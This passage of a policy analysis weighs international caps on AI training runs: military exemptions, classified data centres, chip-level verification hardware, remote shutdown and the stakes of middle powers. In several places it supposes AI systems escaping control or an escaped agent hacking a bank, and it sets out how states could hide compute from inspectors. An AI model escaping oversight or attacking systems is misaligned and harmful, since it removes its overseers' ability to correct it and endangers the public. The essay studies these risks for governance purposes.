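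The two designs also differ on how much notice a state must give before withdrawing. Finke suggests four months, the time the fastest builders have needed to complete a frontier data centre, so that members could respond if an outsider began to catch up. MIRI's 12-month period would give the remaining members more time to dismantle a departing state's capacity, but a government worried about an outsider might not be willing to wait that long.

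### The exemptions governments write

The drafters of these caps have no armies to protect. Governments do, and they usually exempt military work from AI law.

The European Union's 2024 AI Act excludes AI systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity", so it covers private contractors as well as ministries. An excluded system comes under the Act if someone later uses it for civilian purposes. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI and human rights excludes national defence altogether. Its parties also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still respect international law.

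These exclusions suit laws that protect consumers and citizens' rights, but in a training cap the same wording would let a defence ministry hire any AI company to train a model of any size. The rule on later civilian use would come too late, because the dangerous model would already exist.

Weapons treaties contain narrower exceptions.

| Agreement | What stays legal | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
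| Biological Weapons Convention | Germs and toxins for preventive, protective or other peaceful purposes | Types and quantities must fit the purpose |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Protective work, law enforcement and military uses that don't rely on toxicity | Types and quantities must fit the purpose, with a limit of one tonne per state for the most dangerous chemicals |
| Standard nuclear safeguards agreement | Nuclear fuel for submarines, outside normal inspection | The state reports the amount and promises not to use it in weapons |

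The exception for protective work lets scientists keep dangerous germs to develop vaccines, but whether it applies depends on their intent. In 2001 *The New York Times* reported that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet to study the threat. American officials considered this defensive, while some arms control experts thought it broke the convention. "Defensive AI" would be even harder to define, because a model trained to find flaws in a country's own software can also find them in other countries' software.

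The Chemical Weapons Convention's law enforcement exception allows police to use tear gas, which soldiers may not use as a method of warfare. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into a Moscow theatre to end a hostage siege, and more than 120 hostages died. Governments disagreed for years about whether the exception covered such chemicals. In 2021 the convention's members voted that using them as an aerosol was inconsistent with law enforcement. The dispute shows that governments can read an exception written for a mild chemical as allowing a much more dangerous one.

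The one-tonne limit is a more promising precedent because inspectors can check an amount. Each state could, for example, have a small annual compute allowance for training military AI. But even one exempt training run could be too many, because a state can copy a trained model as often as it likes, whereas nerve agent is used up when it is released.

Submarine fuel is a closer parallel to a secret data centre. A state without nuclear weapons may withdraw nuclear fuel from inspection while the fuel powers a submarine. The state must tell the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) how much it has withdrawn, but does not have to reveal classified details. Inspections resume when the fuel returns to peaceful use. Australia and Brazil have opened talks with the agency on such arrangements.

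The same exemption would work badly for AI chips. Inspectors can account for nuclear fuel after it leaves a submarine, but a chip keeps no trace of the computations it has run. A state could withdraw thousands of chips from inspection, complete a forbidden training run and return every chip intact.

### What a military exemption does to each target

Exempting armed forces weakens a training limit least when the limit is aimed at terrorists. Armed forces don't sell their models to the public, and they already guard knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. The main remaining danger is theft. The Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions would still forbid an exempt laboratory from using its model to make such weapons, although the biological convention has no inspectors.

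With automated AI research, a military exemption would legalise the behaviour the cap is meant to prevent. In the two-state illustration, each state gets −25 from an open race. If both kept the cap on companies but raced in military laboratories, each would also lose the ordinary benefit of 5 and get −30. This assumes that a military race is as dangerous as a commercial one. A military race might be slower, but secrecy could make it less careful.

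Discoveries made in exempt laboratories would also be hard to contain. Researchers who found a better training method there could take it back to a company, which could then build a more capable model without exceeding the civilian cap. If the rule applied only to civilian laboratories, both governments would miss the research that led to that model.

An exemption for intelligence services and armed forces would let the groups that most want cyber capability keep training models to break into foreign networks, so the limit would restrain only companies and criminals. Military tools can also be stolen and used by others. In 2017 hackers published an attack tool stolen from the US National Security Agency, and within weeks criminals and foreign states were using it. The WannaCry attack used the tool and disrupted hospitals across Britain.

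An exemption does the most harm to a limit aimed at loss of control, although a cap with an exemption may at first appear to help. If ten laboratories each have an independent 5% chance of losing control of a catastrophic system, the chance that at least one does so is 40%. A cap that stops eight of them but exempts two military laboratories lowers that chance to about 10%.

But the exempt laboratories would probably change. They could take on researchers and chips from the companies that had stopped, while each government worried about what the other was doing in secret. If the risk at each of the two laboratories rose to 20%, the combined chance would be 36%, almost as high as without a cap. The public would then bear most of the treaty's losses for very little extra safety.

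If people could not control superintelligence, an exempt military project would be as fatal as any other. If they could, the exemption would reserve a decisive strategic advantage for the armed forces, which is what a rival fears most. Miotti's ban on "civilian or military" development and MIRI's refusal to exempt armies are therefore consistent with the dangers that Miotti and MIRI describe.

Under a training cap with no military exemption, armed forces could still run existing models to plan operations, analyse intelligence or guide drones, and could train small models freely. An exemption would add the right to train new models above the limit, and negotiators should make that clear before they agree to one.

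### What happens to classified data centres

The US military increasingly wants companies to train models for it. ScatterAI's *Pentagon Plans to Open Classified Data Vaults to Commercial AI Trainers* (2026), relaying a report by *MIT Technology Review*, describes plans for secure sites where companies would train military versions of their models on classified data.

The MIRI draft would immediately conflict with such plans. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), so further training of a model with 100 billion parameters reaches 10²² FLOP after about 17 billion tokens. A small military adaptation would fall outside the rules, but a larger one would need a Chinese inspector's approval, and the technical body's staff would have supervised access to the training data.

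Scher and colleagues anticipate some of this resistance. They suggest that sensitive sites could have more automated monitoring and fewer visits by foreigners, with tighter security during those visits. But if the technical body could not confirm that the chips were being used within the rules, the state would have to switch them off. They admit that other members may consider this lighter treatment unfair. China might well object if most of the lightly monitored sites were American.

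How much a site's operator must reveal depends partly on how low the cap is. Scher and Thiergart describe a method that doesn't require access to code. Inspectors would let chips communicate quickly within groups of, for example, 128, but only slowly with chips outside their group. The chips could still run a finished model that produces text, but the groups could not efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors could also leave a site alone if it had too few chips to exceed the cap in a year.

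| At half of peak speed | Cap of 10²⁴ FLOP | Cap of 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Time for one isolated group of 128 H100s to reach the cap | 6 months | 50 years |
| H100s needed to reach the cap in a year | 64 | 6,400 |

A cap of 10²⁶ would therefore let armed forces keep many small sites private, as long as the sites could not pool their work. Under a cap of 10²⁴, inspectors would have to watch far smaller clusters, and isolating groups of 128 chips would not be enough. Drafters who fear extinction want the lower limit, so they need more intrusive monitoring.

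### Monitoring that keeps a site's secrets

Special hardware might let a military site prove compliance without revealing its work. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes attaching a secure processor to each AI chip. The processor would record what the chip does and could certify a narrow statement, such as that no training run exceeded the limit. A classified data centre could stay disconnected from outside networks and release only that statement.

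This would be much better than an exemption if both sides trusted the hardware, but each would worry about hidden back doors. Experts have long suspected that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened an encryption standard. Aarne and Petrie suggest using two processors, one from each side, and locking the chip if their results differ. That could satisfy both governments' engineers, but the Pentagon and the Chinese army would each have to accept a component designed by the other side in their most secret computers.

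Testing a random sample could catch tampering at the factory. Aarne and Petrie calculate that inspectors who examine one device in a thousand have a 63% chance of finding at least one of 1,000 compromised devices. By the same formula, the chance is 99% for 5,000 compromised devices but only 10% for 100. Sampling therefore works well against a state breaking a cap of 10²⁶, which would take thousands of compromised devices, but offers little protection against the theft of a model, which might take only one.

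A more serious military objection concerns remote shutdown. The MIRI draft allows hardware that would let the executive council disable chips when it cannot verify compliance. Plan A relies on a similar threat. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, which summarises an interview with Plan A co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, describes switches that a rival could use to destroy computing power built after the deal if the agreement collapsed. Another option is to put new data centres in third countries, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where an attack would be less likely to start a world war.

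*Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that a state could use a remote shutdown switch for reasons unrelated to AI safety, for instance if it depended less on AI than its rival did. No army would want its computers to fail at the start of a war. Negotiators could exempt military sites from remote shutdown while still counting the chips there and checking the size of training runs. They would lose a quick way to stop a violation but could still discover one, which matters more for mutual confidence.

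The technology isn't ready. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version of the secure processor in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on such mechanisms and expected it to take another two to five years to develop versions that could withstand a capable state. The American think tank IFP recommends that government and industry build a fully verifiable data centre as a trial. Until such trials succeed, armed forces would have to admit inspectors to their sites, accept crude limits on their chips or switch the chips off.

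Friedman notes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that even with perfect hardware, states would have to trust each other's declarations and believe that inspectors were not gathering intelligence. Astral Codex Ten reports that Plan A expects 98.5% of existing chips to be located and assumes the rival uses the rest for a secret military project. Plan A expects such a project to need more than a decade to become decisive.

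A fixed cap would fail much sooner. If a country had the equivalent of five million H100s, the missing 1.5% would be 75,000. At half of peak speed, these could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in under eight hours and one of 10²⁶ in about a month. A military exemption would make such a site harder to expose, because the government could say it was military and therefore legal, and inspectors would have no right to look inside. Without the exemption, finding a large unregistered cluster would be enough to prove a violation.

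## What middle powers and smaller states want capped

Most states have no large training runs to hide or exempt. They cannot win a race to automate AI research or build superintelligence, but its outcome would affect them. An AI that escaped from an American or Chinese laboratory could do as much harm in Canada or Kenya as at home, and if the laboratory kept control, every other country would depend on the winner. These states would give up no chance at dominance by accepting a cap, though they could lose an AI industry of their own or cheap access to better models.

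The two-state illustration can include an outsider of this kind. The outsider gets the same ordinary benefit of 5 from AI progress as the two racers and faces the same remaining danger. If it fears the winner, it also expects to lose as much as the beaten rival, but it has no chance of winning that amount. A cap again gives all three states 0.

| If the two leaders race | Each leader | Outsider that fears the winner | Outsider that trusts the winner |
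|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorist weapons uplift | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Automated AI research | −25 | −65 | −25 |
| Superintelligence believed uncontrollable | −75 | −115 | −75 |
| Superintelligence believed controllable | −5 | −85 | −5 |

Leaders and outsiders differ most on controllable superintelligence. The leaders only slightly prefer a cap to a race, while an outsider that fears the winner strongly prefers a cap. It would want one even if there were no chance of losing control, because it would still lose 80 to the winner and gain only 5.

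Whether an outside state wants a cap also depends on how much it trusts the winner and how much it needs AI. A poor country that expects a benefit of 15 from cheap AI, and expects the winner to treat it well, gets 5 from a race to controllable superintelligence and would rather have no cap. Outside states therefore don't share one position on a cap.

### Four kinds of interest

A middle power is a state with real economic or diplomatic weight that does not lead frontier AI development. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that scholars have not agreed on a definition. The label covers countries with very different stakes in a cap.

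France wants to build frontier models itself, so the level of a cap matters to its best-known developer, Mistral AI. Under a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, a company whose largest run was 10²⁵ FLOP could still use ten times as much compute, while the leaders could not scale up further. Under the 10²⁴ limit in the MIRI draft, that company's next run could use at most a tenth of the compute of its largest. France should therefore prefer a cap that stops the leaders from scaling up but is high enough for Mistral to catch up.

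French diplomacy is compatible with that interest. President Emmanuel Macron's government asked the UN Security Council to take up AI and security, and he speaks of "real risks to our collective security". But by 22 September France had not signed a call by other leaders for mandatory testing before release. The declaration Macron hosted in November has weaker language on testing and mentions the benefits of open-weight development, on which Mistral built its reputation.

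The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. South Korean companies make much of the memory that AI chips need, and Japan supplies chipmaking chemicals and equipment. A cap would probably reduce demand for all of these products. It would also need help from the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, because the MIRI draft relies on export controls on AI chips and the inputs for making them. Scher and colleagues expect that states with "specific leverage over AI development" might join the United States and China on the council that would run the agreement.

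Of the three, the Dutch government has gone furthest, signing both the September call and the November declaration. Japan signed only the declaration. South Korea is not among the early signatories of either, although its own AI law gives the largest models extra scrutiny, which doesn't put chip sales at risk as a cap might.

The United Arab Emirates hosts data centres for other countries' companies, and in 2025 it announced a five-gigawatt campus with American partners. The MIRI draft would let such a campus keep running existing models for customers, but inspectors would need continuing access to the chips. The rule would apply to any cluster larger than 16 H100s, so it would also cover a well-equipped university in a country that isn't trying to build frontier AI.

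The Emirati foreign minister signed the September call, which mentions verification. According to the article that GCSP republished, the Emirati AI company G42 has a safety framework that increases scrutiny as a model's capabilities pass set thresholds. Like the South Korean law, the framework lets development continue, so a host country can easily accept it. A host country might even profit from a cap if both rivals wanted neutral ground for monitored data centres.

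India and many countries in the Global South care most about access. The same article reports that they judge AI rules by who can use frontier models and on what terms. India had not signed the September call by 22 September and was not among the first signatories in November. The presidents of Kenya and South Africa did sign the September call, which promises stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries" in access to AI's benefits. Sierra Leone signed in November.

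If the aim is to prevent terrorism, a ban on publishing dangerous weights would do more than a training cap, but some middle powers and smaller states may find it harder to accept than a cap on the leaders. Freely published models are often the cheapest good AI a poor country can get, and nobody can revoke a copy it has already downloaded. Those copies would stay in use under a training cap, but a ban on release would end the supply of newer ones.

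### What they have asked for together

The governments outside the two leading countries have backed three main appeals since September 2026.

| Appeal | Dangers it names | Main request |
|---|---|---|
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September | AI that evades safeguards and breaks into real systems | Mandatory testing before release and perhaps an international institution |
| Paris Call, November | Cyber and weapons misuse, loss of control | Common evaluations, shutdown mechanisms and incident alerts |
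| UN risk framework, proposed in November | AI in war, falsehoods and unsafe advanced models | Shared safety measures and independent oversight, within a year |

The September text grew out of messages between heads of government. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) reports that Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, wrote to Mark Carney of Canada, who agreed within ten minutes. Twenty countries and the European Commission signed the first version, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

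That last request comes closest to a cap. The signatories accept that some level of capability should concern every state, but they don't name the level. Crossing it would lead to a meeting, with no duty to stop. The dangers they describe match the incidents of July 2026. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India among the countries that had not signed.

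The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) lists the first six states to sign: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies also signed, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. A day later, the list in *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) also included Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. By 23 November Macron counted 18 heads of state and government.

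The developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to have mechanisms to shut down models under their control, "including during training and internal use". The shutdown promise is stronger than a rule about released products, because a model can be dangerous before anyone sells it. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, and all the signatories agreed to publish evaluation results that are not sensitive. The Dutch version adds "verification", a word missing from the Canadian version, to the areas that need immediate results.

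Under the declaration, developers will support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the text sets no deadline and no common limit on risk. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth. Bessent took part in the discussions, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The declaration binds hardly anyone who could build superintelligence besides Anthropic and OpenAI, and their commitments are voluntary.

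Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with credible and independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). His requests include common approaches to testing, basic transparency and help for countries that cannot afford either. He did not propose a limit on training, but he said that AI models "cannot go faster than the capacity to control their safety", a principle that could justify one. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to do most of the work.

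Such an appeal would have a large audience. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI during the General Assembly's main week in 2026, compared with three in 2017. But many of those concerns have little to do with the size of training runs. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that Guterres, speaking to the Security Council the day after the summit, began with AI in war and AI-driven falsehoods and repeated his call for a treaty on autonomous weapons. The General Assembly had voted 166 to 3 for a resolution on those weapons in December 2024. A training cap would address neither concern, because a small model can steer a drone or write propaganda.

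Public opinion gives these governments some support. In early 2025, the Pew Research Center surveyed more than 28,000 adults in 25 countries about the increased use of AI in daily life. Across those countries, a median of 34% were more concerned than excited, 16% were more excited than concerned, and 42% felt both equally. A median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China, so a cap run by Washington and Beijing alone would put the two less trusted of the three regulators in charge.

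Unease about AI in daily life is not the same as support for a cap, but a US poll asked about something closer to one. The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, found that 64% of respondents thought superintelligence should wait until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites this result and reports that a Reuters/Ipsos poll corroborated it. The question included none of the drawbacks, such as foreign inspectors or worse products. Americans also live in the country most likely to win the race, so people in India or Brazil might answer differently.

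### Leverage without a frontier laboratory

Middle powers and smaller states can't slow the AI race by restraining themselves, because neither the United States nor China is racing against them. They have to influence those two countries, and their best chance is to do so together. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI alone, but that together they can keep meaningful control over their technology. Carney has proposed an international "technology stability" body to help set norms and constraints. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants to broker a global agreement during Britain's coming presidency of the G20.

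A new body would still need something to bargain with, and supply chains are the strongest candidate. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) advises middle powers to plan around uncertainty about how fast the frontier advances and how far the best systems are ahead of cheap alternatives. Controlling a chokepoint in the supply chain helps them in almost every combination of the two. It helps most if progress is fast and the gap is large, because Washington would then have both the motive and the means to keep the best models to itself.

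A coalition worried about superintelligence could use the same chokepoints to demand a cap. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could together make new AI chips much scarcer. This threat has three weaknesses. First, an embargo would slow the leaders' growth but wouldn't stop the next training run, because chips already in data centres would keep working and existing factories could go on making more for some time. Second, ASML's machines contain American components, which gives Washington leverage over ASML. Third, a state can't easily use one chokepoint for two purposes. If the Dutch government withheld machines to force a halt, it would risk losing the access to American models that its position in the supply chain was supposed to protect.

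Macron instead argued at the Barbados summit that companies should have to accept the Paris Call's principles before they can enter signatories' markets, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Rich markets matter to companies that need revenue to pay for training, and such a rule would cover Google and Meta as well as the companies that signed. But it would apply only when a company sells a model, so a laboratory that kept a powerful model for its own research could ignore it, as could a government project, which would have no customers.

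Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wants conditions attached to the sale of AI. She said that an AI company should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a model in an emergency. Liability might make companies more careful. The kill switch would protect Barbados from a model it had bought, but not from an escaped agent attacking from a data centre abroad.

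### Dependence on Washington or Beijing

Events in 2026 showed how little control many of these countries have over their access to AI models. Anthropic extended access to its Mythos model to governments and institutions in 15 partner countries. Less than two weeks later, in June, the US government told the company to cut off all foreign users from both Mythos and the more limited Fable, as Winter-Levy and colleagues recount. Although the government later lifted the restriction, a country that had begun using these models to protect its banks would have lost access overnight, for reasons unrelated to its own conduct.

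The United States has also warned 35 partner countries that they cannot belong to both American and Chinese AI initiatives, according to a leaked State Department letter described in *The US is about to make its allies pick a side* (Stanciuc, 2026). A coalition that wanted to press the United States and China equally would have to recruit from those countries. Gideon Rachman argues in The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026) that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will deepen that dependence.

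Public appeals don't bind the companies in the race either. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. Shortly afterwards, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. The American Enterprise Institute cited this plan to argue that others would keep racing.

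These objections are convincing against the idea that middle powers could impose a cap on two unwilling leaders, but they are weaker if the leaders already want one. During a race, Washington and Beijing can ignore a country that is years behind. Under a cap, any state that stays outside could take in displaced researchers and chips and eventually catch up. The two leaders would then need the middle powers' consent, and the middle powers could ask for something in return.

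### The comparison with the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) shows what middle powers and smaller states might want in return for accepting a cap on AI training. States that gave up the bomb got a recognised right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament. Nearly every country joined. India refused, arguing that the treaty permanently divided the world into states that could have the bomb and states that could not, and later built its own.

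A training cap could create a similar division. American companies and, to a lesser extent, Chinese ones own most of the large models that the MIRI draft would leave in use. Although the cap would apply equally to every country from the day of signing, a French or Indian company would have to stay under it while its foreign competitors sold models from earlier runs that nobody could legally repeat.

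How long the division between leaders and newcomers lasts depends on the research restrictions meant to make the treaty work. Better training methods would eventually let newcomers match the leaders' old models without breaking the limit, but the MIRI draft restricts research to prevent such improvements. Loosening those restrictions would therefore be fairer to latecomers but less safe. A state that fears extinction may accept permanent inferiority in AI to avoid it, but a state that fears only terrorism or American dominance has no reason to.

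Drafters could remove the inequality by banning the old models too, as Miotti's 2023 text does. But every country would then lose AI that its hospitals and companies already use, which wouldn't appeal to states that want more access. Sharing the old models is more promising because a company can let another country use a model without handing over its weights, whereas a nuclear power can't share the security it gets from its bombs without spreading them.

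Scher and colleagues expect to draw other states in with benefits such as security and access to AI infrastructure, and to use sanctions where benefits are not enough. After June 2026, a promise of access from Washington will not satisfy a careful government. A better model is the reserve of reactor fuel that the IAEA keeps in Kazakhstan, which a member state can buy from if its normal supply fails for political reasons. An international body could run existing models on computers in several regions, so that no single government could turn them off. Participants at the Barbados summit have already proposed shared regional pools of AI chips, but for development and without linking them to a cap.

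Such a reserve would have to keep the safeguards that stop models from helping people build weapons, and American and Chinese companies would have to trust its operators with the weights of their best models. Theft of those weights would undo much of the work of keeping them from terrorists. The companies might reasonably offer slightly older models, whose theft would do less harm. That could still serve a clinic in Sierra Leone well, since a model one generation behind is far better than none.

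France would probably want more than access to someone else's model, because that doesn't sustain a French AI industry. It might ask for a limit high enough for Mistral to catch up, or a fixed date for reviewing the research restrictions. The Netherlands might ask for a seat on the council, and the Emirates for a share of the monitored data centres. India could demand the most, since it has stayed out of the NPT for more than half a century and still has both nuclear weapons and a civil nuclear trade with the United States.
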